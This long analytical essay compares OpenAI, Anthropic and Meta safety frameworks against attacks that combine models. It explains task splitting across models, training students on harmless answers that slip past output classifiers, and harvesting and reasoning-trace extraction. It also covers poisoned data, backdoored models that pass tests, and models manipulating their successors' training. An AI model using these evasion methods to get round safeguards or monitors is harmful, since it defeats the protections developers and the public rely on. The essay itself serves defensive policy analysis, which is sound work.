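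Developers seldom decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold from test scores alone. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) says that tests and expert assessments together led the company to conclude that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, criticises that framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. OpenAI's advisory group may weigh all the available evidence, so it could consider an experiment in which a pair of models crossed a threshold, but it has no duty to look for one.

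### The attacker whom testers imitate

If testers put in less effort than an attacker would, they will underestimate what the model can do. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or prompting the model to reason step by step.

OpenAI wants its tests to approximate all the capability that the attacker in its threat scenario could "extract from the deployment candidate model", the model it plans to release. Testers use the most capable settings, a version that hardly ever refuses, and the "best presently-available scaffolds", which are software that gives a model tools, memory and a way of working through a long task.

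Scaffolds often pass part of a job to another model, so testers could pair the candidate with an open-weight model and still follow OpenAI's wording. The wording doesn't require this, because the passage doesn't mention other developers' models. Testers also have less reason to add a weak model at this stage, since it is useful mainly because it complies with harmful requests, and the version under test already refuses almost nothing.

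A student model trained on the candidate's answers is harder to fit in. Training a student does, in a sense, extract capability from the candidate, but the techniques OpenAI lists all involve running the candidate itself. OpenAI also says testers might fine-tune a model if the company plans to release its weights. That means training the candidate further, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, not training someone else's model on the candidate's outputs. The framework also covers distilled models that show an unexpectedly large increase in capability, but only those that OpenAI distils and deploys itself.

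OpenAI could still include either kind of attack in its assessment later. The company treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, watches for new ways of drawing out capabilities, and repeats its tests as needed. The method of Kaunismaa and colleagues is arguably one such way, although it draws out the capabilities of a different model from the one OpenAI is assessing.

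Meta addresses combinations of models more directly than OpenAI or Anthropic. It says it "may additionally explore how risks may materialize in combination with other models" by splitting up tasks. This is the decomposition attack of Jones and colleagues, but Meta doesn't commit to testing for it or explain how the results would affect a model's rating.

When Meta checks its safeguards, the attackers it considers depend on how it releases the model. If people can only use the model through a service, Meta considers attackers who send requests, using jailbreaks or worked examples in the prompt. If it releases the weights or lets customers fine-tune the model, it also considers attackers who can train the model further. An elicitation attack fits neither description, because the attacker only sends requests to the guarded model and does the training on another company's open-weight model. But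 Meta offers these attackers as examples and says it wants realistic scenarios instead of a fixed list of techniques, so its staff could add elicitation attacks without changing the framework.

Anthropic describes its attackers by skill and resources. For known chemical and biological weapons, it describes individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For new ones, it describes a well-resourced team, perhaps with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Such a team could easily afford to train a student model as Kaunismaa and colleagues did, but Anthropic doesn't specify which techniques testers should try on the team's behalf. The October 2024 version of its framework required testers to match the efforts expected of potential attackers. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises only "significant effort" in investigating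 the case for risk.

### Other models as a baseline or as a partner

Most misuse thresholds depend on uplift, so a developer has to decide what to compare the new model with. The table gives invented success rates for novices attempting a harmful task.

| What the novices can use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The tools of 2021 | 5% |
| Those tools and an existing open-weight model | 15% |
| Those tools and the new model | 20% |
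| Those tools and both models | 40% |

The new model adds 15 percentage points compared with the tools of 2021, but only 5 compared with the open-weight model. Novices who already have the open-weight model and then also get the new one go from 15% to 40%, a gain of 25 points. The new model therefore looks less dangerous when the developer compares it with the open-weight model instead of the 2021 tools, and more dangerous when novices can use both models together.

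OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry measures a new model's uplift against a fixed 2021 baseline, so progress by other developers doesn't reduce the measured uplift. Anthropic suggests a similar baseline for new weapons, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. In its uplift studies, Meta compares people who have the new model with a control group that has textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. This baseline rises as existing models improve, so each model in a series could add too little to the one before it to look dangerous, even if the total increase was large.

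However, Meta's method could detect combinations better. If the people with the new model can also use everything the control group has, the study would measure the 25-point gain in the example. They would also need versions of the existing models that don't refuse, and would have to think of dividing the task between models. A study that gives one group only the new model would miss the combination.

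#### When another company's model is already dangerous

When OpenAI decides how much protection its own model needs, its advisory group also considers the existing risk from other companies' models that have crossed OpenAI's thresholds, and any public evidence of how those companies protect their models.

OpenAI may also change its requirements if a rival releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release could greatly increase the risk in the world and limit what its own safeguards can achieve. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

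Anthropic uses the term "marginal risk analysis" for the argument that its systems add relatively little to the risks other AI systems unavoidably pose. If Anthropic finds that industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on this argument to go ahead, its regular risk reports must compare its models and protections with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If the argument is a major factor in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its share of the total is small. Meta considers information about comparable models when it assesses the remaining risk, but its framework does not expressly permit it to relax safeguards because of a rival.

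These clauses make sense if the rival's model can substitute for the developer's own. An attacker who can freely use an equally strong model doesn't need the guarded one, so extra protection on the guarded one prevents little harm. But the release of a weaker model without safeguards is a reason for stricter safeguards, because attackers can use it together with the guarded model, which makes the guarded model's help more valuable to them.

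OpenAI's staff could catch this problem under the company's condition about overall risk if they considered attackers who use both models. They might not think to, because the advisory group reviews only outside models that have crossed a threshold, and the weak model in such an attack usually won't have crossed one. In the experiments of Jones and colleagues, the weak model that gained the most from a stronger model's help could do almost none of the work alone.

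### Whether safety is a property of a model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made a more general objection in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. They argued that safety depends on the setting in which people use a model, so nobody can establish it by examining the model alone. In one of their examples, a phishing email may look like an ordinary message from a colleague, because the harm lies in the attachment or linked web page, which the model that wrote the email has no access to. A developer could therefore make a model refuse to write phishing emails only by making it refuse to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for example in the systems that scan emails and web pages.

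Decomposition attacks fit this argument well, because the harm depends on what another model later does with the guarded model's answer. The argument is weaker against capability tests, because testers can find out what a model could do for an attacker without guessing a user's intentions, though they must make assumptions about the attacker's skill, tools and access. The frameworks already contain such assumptions, so in practice their developers accept that danger depends partly on the setting, but they have been slow to treat other companies' models as part of it. The argument also doesn't show that protections on the model itself are useless. In the chemistry experiments, attackers restricted to harmless data got about a third less improvement from training than those who used harmful answers.

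A developer can reply that it is responsible only for its own model, since that is the only one it can test and control. Anthropic makes part of this argument when it separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, reasoning that no single developer can ensure industry-wide safety.

Developers can't fully control other companies' models. OpenAI, for example, can't recall a Llama model that people have already downloaded. The argument that developers can't test combinations with those models is much weaker, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it alongside their own. Meta already tests a group of comparable models, including other companies', and publishes the results alongside its own. A developer that found a dangerous combination could also restrict its own model without controlling the other one.

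The practical difficulty is choosing which combinations to test. Each new model can be paired with many existing ones, and an attacker may pair it with a model built after the test. A developer can't reasonably be expected to test every pair, but it can still include some carefully chosen partner models in its tests.

### When a test of one model covers a pair

In some cases, testing the strong model alone is enough. Let $p(W)$ be an attacker's best chance of success with only a weak, unguarded model, $p(W, S_g)$ the chance with that model and a guarded strong one, and $p(S_u)$ the chance with the strong model after testers have removed its refusals. Then, under certain conditions,

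$$p(W) \le p(W, S_g) \le p(S_u)$$

The first inequality holds because an attacker with both models can always ignore the guarded one. The second holds if the strong model could do the weak model's share of the work at least as well, and if testers let the strong model divide the task as an attacker would. In that case the pair can't outperform the strong model with its refusals removed, so if $p(S_u)$ is below the level that worries the developer, the pair's $p$ is too.

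Likewise, in the treasure hunt, if the surveyor had the clue, ignored the rules and still couldn't find the prize, the contestant's nephew would be no help to him unless the nephew knew something he didn't. For instance, the nephew might know that the villagers had rebuilt the tower at a different height.

A weak general-purpose model could also be better than the strong one at part of the task. Some of Meta's more serious biological scenarios involve specialised design tools, which can do things that a chatbot can't. An open-weight model released after the test might have a skill the strong model lacks. In such cases the second inequality can fail, and testers would have to test the pair together.

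Student models need separate treatment because further training can give them abilities their teacher lacks. The students in the chemistry experiments mostly remained well below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a test of that model with its refusals removed would usually have covered them. But on one task, a student trained by the newer Claude 4 Opus scored well above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Testing an older model therefore doesn't establish an upper limit on the abilities of students trained by its successors. Reinforcement learning could also, in principle, make a student more capable than its own teacher.

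The test is much less informative about a model that has crossed the threshold. Suppose the weak model succeeds 10% of the time, the strong model without refusals succeeds 80% of the time, and the developer considers anything above 40% dangerous. After the developer adds safeguards to the strong model, the two models together might succeed 15% of the time or 70%. Both figures are consistent with the test, which can't show whether the safeguards work because the testers removed the model's refusals before running it.

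Repeating the test on the safeguarded model alone wouldn't be enough either. In the 2025 benchmark by Brown and colleagues, GPT-5 refused nearly every dangerous biology question when asked directly, but splitting the questions up still produced correct answers to about half of them. OpenAI now calls rerunning capability tests on a safeguarded model a flawed way to check its protections, and instead assesses each safeguard separately.

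Testing one model is therefore enough mainly for models below the thresholds, which offer attackers the least. In August 2026, OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had crossed its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and on 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had. Testing a version of Astra that doesn't refuse requests can no longer rule out a dangerous combination, so the risk depends on how much useful help attackers can still get from Astra despite its safeguards.

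## What the frameworks' safeguards and security rules cover

Once a developer decides that a model is dangerous, its framework sets out the protections it should apply. In an appendix to their paper, Kaunismaa and colleagues argue that these protections overlook the attack they had demonstrated. They discuss the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and make two claims. One is that the companies concentrate on protecting the service, through refusals and output classifiers, and on protecting the weights, but don't mention attacks that use models in combination. The other is that the frameworks describe at length how to protect against prompt injection, data poisoning and model extraction. (In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page, so that the model acts against its user's wishes.)

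The first claim holds up fairly well against newer texts, although some general clauses are broad enough to include combined attacks. The second is mostly wrong. The researchers may have used old documents, since their reference list gives the 2023 versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks. By the time the paper appeared in January 2026, OpenAI had issued version 2 (April 2025) and Anthropic had reached version 2.2 (May 2025). The list gives Google DeepMind's September 2025 version, which the company has since updated.

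### What weight security and output filters miss

Nearly all the frameworks have rules on securing model weights. Stronger weight security wouldn't prevent someone from using a model repeatedly and learning enough from its outputs to reproduce many of its capabilities.

Even very thorough weight security can leave a developer's model open to use in attacks that combine several models. In its October 2024 plans, Anthropic listed seventeen security controls, including requiring more than one person to authorise access to the weights, planting fake weights as bait for intruders, and sweeping offices for surveillance devices. These controls restrict what employees and intruders can access, but a customer with an ordinary account doesn't need to get past them because the company sends them the model's answers.

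OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. Under the framework, OpenAI limits the rate at which its own authorised personnel can access "unreleased model parameters" through an interface, and it monitors that access. This measure doesn't limit how many questions a customer can ask a released model.

Output filters fail for a different reason. They block dangerous answers, but the answers in an elicitation attack are harmless, so a more accurate filter would still let them through.

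Kaunismaa and colleagues tested this on a demonstration system guarded by Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that Sharma and colleagues described in 2025. Their first attempt failed because the system refused 99.92% of their harmless questions about making organic compounds, even one asking which chemical is the easiest and safest to make. So they asked about everyday subjects that involve chemistry, such as soap-making. Training on these answers produced the 49.0% recovery mentioned earlier, compared with 47.2% for harmless answers from a version of Claude without the classifiers. The researchers collected the two sets of answers in different ways, so the small difference in recovery means little. But the classifiers clearly hadn't made the answers they let through much less useful for training.

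The failed first attempt shows that a filter can block this attack if its developer lets it refuse almost everything on a subject, but that would have severe drawbacks. The system in that attempt also refused about 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, the science test mentioned earlier, and still let the soap-making answers through. The researchers conclude that a company relying on filters would have to block the chemistry of soap and cheese.

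This result matters for Anthropic's framework because the company defines a good filter by how well it resists jailbreaks. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to keep classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", and it plans to keep assessing the threat of jailbreaks through red-teaming (having people attack a system to find its weaknesses), bug bounties and threat intelligence. Anthropic could keep that promise without making any progress against an attacker who doesn't need a jailbreak.

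### How the clauses apply to each route

The table shows how four documents treat the four routes between models. "Required" would mean that the developer has to address the route, "named" means that the document mentions it, and "implied" means that a general clause would include it if read literally. For Anthropic, the table covers the part of the policy that matches capability thresholds with protections. That part also summarises commitments from the policy's other sections and from related documents.

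| Document | Splitting a task | Training on harmless answers | Harvesting outputs | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Implied: "all plausible known vectors" | Implied by the same clause | Implied by the same clause; one suggested safeguard is monitoring "aggregate usage patterns" | Implied: "subversion by an adversary" |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Implied: "materially contribute" | Implied by the same clause | Implied by the same clause | Implied for break-ins: "unauthorized access, disclosure, or compromise" |
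| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Implied: "usage of product surfaces" | Implied by the same clause if the attacker trains the student | Not mentioned if one party harvests and another does the harm | Implied: "training processes or data that are out of line" |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2 (April 2026) | Named, but optional: "in combination with other models" | Implied: "cannot materially enable any of the catastrophic outcomes" | Implied by the same clause | Implied: testing "consistently fails to predict deployment behavior" |

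None of the four documents requires the developer to address any of the routes specifically. Only Meta's names a combined attack, but it came out after the paper, and the appendix doesn't discuss Meta. Most of the coverage therefore depends on how a company's staff choose to interpret its general clauses.

#### OpenAI

Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards against misuse before it releases a model rated "High" for biology and chemistry or for cybersecurity. OpenAI can show that the safeguards are adequate by establishing that they deal with "all plausible known vectors of enabling severe harm". It can make one or more of three arguments: that users cannot get the dangerous ability out of the model, that monitors catch misusers before they do too much harm, or that the company gives access only to people it has reason to trust.

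Decomposition and elicitation attacks are both already known. Jones and colleagues published their decomposition attacks in 2024, and Kaunismaa and colleagues disclosed their elicitation results to model developers before publishing. So, read literally, the clause means that OpenAI's staff should consider both attacks whenever they review the safeguards of a "High" model, match any attack they find plausible with a safeguard, and decide how to measure whether that safeguard works.

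OpenAI could reply that these attacks don't yet enable severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A student model that closes two-fifths of the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet may well be too weak to enable harm on that scale. That position is reasonable for now, but stronger teacher models have already produced better students, so OpenAI would need to review it for each new model.

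The definition in OpenAI's newer document, the Frontier Governance Framework, is easier to meet. It includes risks that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths, or to at least $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. A small group that used a student model to carry out a chemical attack could meet that threshold while harming far fewer than the thousands of people specified in the Preparedness Framework. Because the definition requires only a material contribution, it can also cover attacks in which the guarded model provides only part of the help.

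If OpenAI addressed these attacks under version 2, some of its three kinds of argument would be much more useful than others. Refusals offer little protection because the attacker sends requests that the model has no reason to refuse. Monitoring is more promising for split tasks, and OpenAI suggests monitoring aggregate usage patterns as well as single requests. However, it describes the monitors as models trained to detect harmful tasks and jailbreak attempts, and a thousand questions about ordinary chemistry contain neither. In an elicitation attack, OpenAI also can't monitor what the attacker does after getting the answers.

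Access controls are best suited to countering elicitation and harvesting. OpenAI's suggestions include verifying customers' identities, setting different rate limits for different users, and preventing a banned person from opening new accounts at scale. It also suggests measuring how many accounts its own testers can open without being noticed, which would help test defenses against harvesters who use thousands of accounts. Kaunismaa and colleagues likewise recommend vetting people before giving them advanced scientific help.

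However, OpenAI calls the appendix containing these examples illustrative and says it isn't a definitive checklist. Later in the same appendix, though, it says it "will require" security controls for "High" models, such as multi-factor authentication, strict limits on access and regular outside audits. OpenAI has therefore committed to particular ways of protecting its systems from intruders, but has left open how it will protect against someone who learns from the model's answers.

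The difference is clearest for models that speed up AI research. OpenAI rates a model "High" in this area if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. At that level, version 2 requires security controls but no safeguards against misuse. OpenAI must therefore protect the weights from theft, but it need not stop a competitor from training a student model on the model's engineering work. Coding and work as an agent were among the main capabilities harvesters sought from Claude. The same model might also rate "High" for cybersecurity, which would require misuse safeguards, but those would target cyberattacks.

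Version 2 doesn't specify any standard of protection for the most dangerous models. OpenAI wrote that it would halt further development of a "Critical" model until it had specified suitable safeguards, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching those thresholds. Two weeks later it placed Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The changes Axios lists include stronger monitoring throughout development, earlier safeguards, and more protection when OpenAI scales up the later stages of training. These changes concern how OpenAI builds its own models, and don't indicate whether the new version will cover anyone else's models.

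#### Anthropic

Anthropic's clause is well suited to decomposition attacks. For models that could help people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the developer's products or by stealing weights. This wording applies even if no single answer was harmful and the attacker also used another model. Someone who gets the difficult chemistry from Claude and the rest from an open-weight model has still become more dangerous by using Claude. The same is true of someone who trains a student model on Claude's answers and then uses that model.

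The wording fits harvesting less well. Suppose a company collects millions of Claude's answers, trains a model on them and releases the weights, and a stranger uses the model in an attack. The clause concerns people who become more dangerous through "their usage of product surfaces". The stranger never used an Anthropic product, and the company that did isn't attacking anyone, so neither clearly falls under the clause. Yet this is the most likely way for harvesting to spread a dangerous ability to the public.

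The clause is also only a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic expects to meet it continuously for this threshold but says it can't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting. Its own plans rely mainly on classifiers, access controls for trusted users, and searches for jailbreaks. It also says the argument will probably require restrictions on the model's behaviour and quick action against violations of its usage policy. A developer could do all of this and still not know how much its harmless answers would improve another model.

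For systems that could help make new kinds of weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its protections to more uses, identify the most worrying "threat pathways" and share recommendations with policymakers. Those pathways could reasonably include combinations of models. Its October 2024 plans, which it described as non-binding, also included a process for sharing information about threats with partners. Anthropic had jailbreaks in mind, but this process could also help companies notice an attacker who splits one task among them.

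#### Meta

Meta aims to ensure that a model with safeguards can't materially enable any of the catastrophes in Meta's framework. Like Anthropic's clause, this goal is defined by the outcome, so it could cover help that reaches an attacker through a second model. But for chemical and biological risks, Meta judges its safeguards largely by how often the model refuses.

As an illustration, Meta would expect a model to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a set of questions that could support the development of biological weapons, and at least 40% of the time under a typical range of attacks. Meta says it may raise these thresholds where the risk is greater. But refusing every question would show only that a model recognises dangerous questions. In the 2025 benchmark by Brown and colleagues, splitting the questions up got round GPT-5's refusals.

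Meta's cybersecurity measures are more relevant. For models with strong abilities that both attackers and defenders could use, the company plans to repeat its tests with whatever system-level protections are available, such as classifiers that read whole conversations, strict rate limits, identity controls and logging. A conversation-level classifier could detect parts of a split task that look harmless individually, if the attacker sends them in the same conversation. Rate limits would slow down an attacker harvesting outputs. Meta doesn't have a similar list for chemistry and biology, where the evidence for elicitation attacks is strongest.

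### Prompt injection, extraction and poisoning

The second claim is that the frameworks extensively detail protections against three other attacks. For prompt injection, this is true only of Meta, which tests models for it in common uses by agents and describes a defence, LlamaFirewall, that screens inputs and checks the model's reasoning. Neither of OpenAI's documents discusses prompt injection.

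"Model extraction" is harder to judge because the term has two meanings. In computer security, it often means copying a model by sending it many queries and training on the replies. If the frameworks covered this in detail, they would already address harvesting and much of the elicitation attack. But Kaunismaa and colleagues list extraction with model theft as an attack on the weights. In that sense they are right, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all have rules on protecting weights. The appendix would have been clearer if it had stated which meaning it used, because a reader who assumes the usual one will think that developers have promised a defence against copying through queries, and none of the documents in the table contains such a promise.

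The claim about data poisoning has the least support. OpenAI's two documents and Meta's don't mention data poisoning by name. Some of their clauses are relevant to it, but none would catch the kinds of poisoning that have worked in experiments.

OpenAI promises in its Frontier Governance Framework to protect training data from unauthorised access and compromise. This would apply if an intruder broke in and altered a data set, but not if an attacker put the 250 poisoned documents from Souly and colleagues' experiments on a public website, because the developer would collect those documents itself.

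Developers have stricter written rules for software than for text. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must vet outside suppliers and software libraries for "High" models. In 2024, Anthropic planned to require records of where each software package came from. Neither requirement covers text written by another company's model, which can also carry something harmful into a new model.

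Anthropic comes closest to checking the training data itself. Once models can automate AI research, it plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for several kinds of problem, including training data that conflicts with Claude's constitution, the public document that describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. This search could catch examples that openly teach a model to deceive, but it would be much less likely to catch the innocuous answers that Draganov and colleagues used to plant a hidden preference.

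Developers could also look for poisoning in the finished model's behaviour. OpenAI's safeguards against a misaligned model cover one that an adversary has subverted, which would include a model with a backdoor. A backdoor could also cause one of Meta's threat scenarios, in which a model's performance in tests consistently fails to predict what it does after release. But Meta tests for this scenario mainly by checking whether a model can detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour. A model with a backdoor doesn't need that ability, so it could pass Meta's check if no tester entered the trigger.

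In one respect Anthropic goes further than the paper suggests. Among the dangers of misaligned AI, it mentions systems that could manipulate how their successors are trained, which would pass an unwanted behaviour from one model to another without any human attacker. Anthropic recommends code review, limits on what internal models may do, and monitoring of their work. These measures make sense when the first model belongs to the same company, but they help little when the text comes from a model that someone else built, because Anthropic can't see how that model works or who has tampered with it.

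### When a new model appears elsewhere

A new open-weight model can make an existing guarded model more dangerous, so the rules on when a company must reassess a released model matter as much as the model's initial safeguards.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies again when the company significantly changes how it offers an existing model, such as by letting customers fine-tune it or by releasing the weights. Another company's release doesn't count as such a change. The Frontier Governance Framework has a broader rule for models covered by the EU AI Act. OpenAI will update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. It must also record the foreseeable conditions under which that case might fail, and the release of a better open-weight model that attackers could combine with OpenAI's could be one of them.

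But the examples OpenAI gives are further training of its own model, new connections between the model and OpenAI's systems, and serious incidents. Every six months, OpenAI also decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it won't consider an update necessary if a model's capabilities haven't materially changed. That exception could apply to a model with safeguards whose risk had risen only because attackers could combine it with a new model. OpenAI's staff would then have to notice the danger in some other way and use the broader rule.

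Meta's commitments are stronger here. It promises to update its report when "a change in circumstances" materially alters its earlier assessment, and it says it needs to monitor developments in the wider AI ecosystem to judge whether its safeguards are still adequate. Its examples of such changes are a major incident and a release with fewer restrictions, so an update prompted by other models would still depend on someone at Meta recognizing that those models affect its assessment.

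### Protections outside the frameworks

A developer may have protections that its framework doesn't mention. Anthropic disclosed three harvesting campaigns on 23 February 2026, the day before version 3.0 of its policy took effect. Its staff had evidently been tracking harvesters for some time. Yet Anthropic's public log, which summarises each new version of the policy up to 26 May 2026, doesn't mention distillation or attacks that combine models. OpenAI stopped a campaign in July 2026, but its Preparedness Framework doesn't mention distillation by outsiders.

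It still matters whether a protection is part of the framework. Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, any employee can report a suspected violation, and the company has to investigate it. Meta is developing a similar procedure, which would protect employees from retaliation. If a company stopped looking for harvesters, an employee could complain but couldn't point to a broken commitment. Commercial interest won't always keep a company looking, since the loss of a small but dangerous set of answers may not threaten sales.

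Companies could show in their public safety reports whether they have considered these attacks, but their frameworks don't require it. OpenAI prepares an internal Safeguards Report that should list the ways a release could lead to severe harm and the protections against each. An elicitation attack would appear there if staff had considered it. The report goes to the company's advisory group. OpenAI also publishes information about the safeguards on "High" models, but may shorten or redact it to protect safety or intellectual property.

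Anthropic publishes partly redacted Risk Reports on how its models' capabilities, the threats and the protections fit together, and it aims to have independent experts review them. Meta makes the most specific promise, which is to list the attacks it used to test a model's refusals on biological risks and justify the choice. An outsider could then see whether those attacks included splitting questions between models. If a company's report omits distillation, a reader can't tell whether the staff studied the danger and thought it small, or never studied it.

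## Defences against output harvesting

Developers do more against harvesting than their frameworks require. They check who opens an account, look for accounts that work together, hide the model's reasoning, filter requests and answers, and sometimes alter the answers. These measures make harvesting on the scale of the 2026 campaigns harder. The chemistry experiments needed only a few thousand harmless questions, and most of these measures do little to stop someone from asking that many.

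### Who gets an account

Providers can check customers' identities before accepting any requests. In February 2026, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because harvesters had used these routes most often to set up fraudulent accounts. OpenAI strengthened its sign-up controls after the campaign of July 2026, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. Identity checks can catch a false name, but they can't reveal what a customer will do with the answers. They are also hardest on people with little paperwork, such as students, independent researchers and the founders of new companies.

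A developer can also give someone access to a model but block its answers on certain subjects. Anthropic's safeguards stop Claude Fable 5 from answering cybersecurity questions, which Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) consider a sensible trade-off in that field in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. Zhipu gave up on harvesting Fable because of these safeguards, but then turned to models with weaker ones. The safeguards also prevent security staff from using Fable for legitimate cybersecurity work.

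### Accounts that act together

A harvester's request often looks ordinary, so developers compare activity across accounts. Anthropic saw DeepSeek's accounts send identical patterns of requests at coordinated times and share payment methods, which suggested that someone was spreading one job across them. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI also recommends watching for customers who use far more than their subscription price would suggest, new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, and traffic on the scale of a large company. Okdiario reports that when OpenAI confirms a violation, it acts against the whole network of accounts.

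Honest customers can show the same signs. Thirty students on a university course might share a payment method and start the same exercise at the same hour. A start-up may use its full allowance on the day it launches a product.

Detection also tends to come late. Javaheri and colleagues infer from the public reports that developers mostly recognise campaigns in hindsight, because harvesters use many accounts in different places and their requests are hard to connect as they arrive. Even MiniMax's campaign, which Anthropic caught in progress, reached more than 13 million exchanges. The monitor that groups similar conversations to catch split tasks works in real time, but it looks for signs of harm, which harvesters' questions seldom contain.

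### Keeping the reasoning hidden

OpenAI puts particular effort into protecting its models' reasoning traces. It trains the models to recognise and refuse attempts to extract the traces, while still answering ordinary requests for an explanation. Classifiers check incoming requests for extraction attempts, and other classifiers check outputs for leaked reasoning, including text the models pass to outside tools. OpenAI can withhold parts of an answer that might expose reasoning, according to Tom's Hardware.

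OpenAI also changed how its service handles encrypted reasoning, which harvesters had been copying into new conversations to get a model to write it out. For GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, introduced on 17 November 2026, the service links each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If someone edits an earlier message, the service discards the reasoning that followed. Older models, which have weaker protections, can't read the new models' reasoning. The change is probably a minor inconvenience for honest developers whose software edits past messages, since the model may have to repeat some of its work.

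On 20 November, OpenAI published results from an internal test of these protections. Six attacker models tried to extract reasoning and adapted their methods to the system's replies. Their success rate at recovering reasoning from an earlier request was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. A report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, describes the test as black-box, meaning that the attackers could not see the system's internal workings.

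This is a large improvement. July's two-day surge involved 16,000 requests. At the measured rates, that many would yield about 8,640 traces of earlier reasoning from the old model and 32 from the new one. A real harvester might beat these averages by repeating any technique that works. OpenAI ran the test itself, and a patient team of people might find methods that automated attackers miss. The success rates also don't show how often the safeguards refuse an honest request to explain an answer.

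The test also counts only stolen reasoning. A harvester can instead train a student model on the final answers, reasoning summaries and records of tool use that every customer receives, so even a success rate of zero would not rule out this kind of harvesting. OpenAI acknowledges that a model trained on many harmless outputs may learn skills that also apply to cyberattacks.

#### Rebuilding the reasoning from a summary

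Javaheri and colleagues tested how much a harvester loses by seeing only summaries. They had a weak model write out a plausible full working from the teacher's summary and final answer, then trained a student on these reconstructions. They tried this first with open models so that they could compare the reconstructions with the teacher's real traces. The student trained on reconstructions initially did worse than one trained on the real traces. After both had also gone through reinforcement learning, they performed essentially the same on the two harder sets of maths problems.

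The researchers got a similar result with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, whose real traces they obtained through a variant of the replay attack. (They disclosed their results to the companies.) They also trained a student on reconstructions from Gemini Flash 3.6, but Google had already fixed the flaw, so they had no real traces for comparison.

One proposed explanation is that training on traces widens the range of problems a student model can solve at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then makes it solve them reliably. If so, the traces only need to show the student a usable method, even if the teacher never wrote those exact steps.

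The student models had at most 3 billion parameters and worked only on maths, so larger models and other subjects could behave differently. In OpenAI's cybersecurity study, students trained on exact reasoning kept their lead after reinforcement learning at the highest computing budget, so hiding the reasoning may still matter for the hardest tasks. Hiding it also helps keep passwords and other secrets in a trace from leaking, which gives developers another good reason to continue.

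### Answers that make poor training data

The agencies' advisory also recommends that companies "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts", so that harvesters gain less. Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards to make its outputs less useful for illicit distillation without making the service worse for legitimate customers. A leak of the source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, revealed one such measure. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service silently added descriptions of invented tools to the instructions for some sessions.

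#### How antidistillation sampling works

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known method of this kind. A language model chooses each token at random, with a probability assigned to each option. Antidistillation sampling changes these probabilities so that the teacher more often picks tokens that are still plausible but would make a student trained on them worse.

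The developer doesn't know which student a harvester will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in, called the proxy. Let $p(x;\theta)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the next token $x$. Let $\theta_T$ be the teacher's weights, $\theta_P$ the proxy's, and $\ell(\theta_P)$ the proxy's error on a task that the developer wants to protect. Training the proxy on token $x$ for one small step of size $\eta$ changes its error by

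$$\Delta(x) = \ell\big(\theta_P + \eta \nabla \log p(x;\theta_P)\big) - \ell(\theta_P)$$

A positive $\Delta(x)$ means that learning from the token makes the proxy worse. The teacher then chooses its next token with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{\log p(x;\theta_T)}{\tau} + \lambda \Delta(x)\right)$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature, which controls how random the teacher's choices are, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the developer favours damaging tokens. With $\lambda = 0$, the teacher behaves normally.

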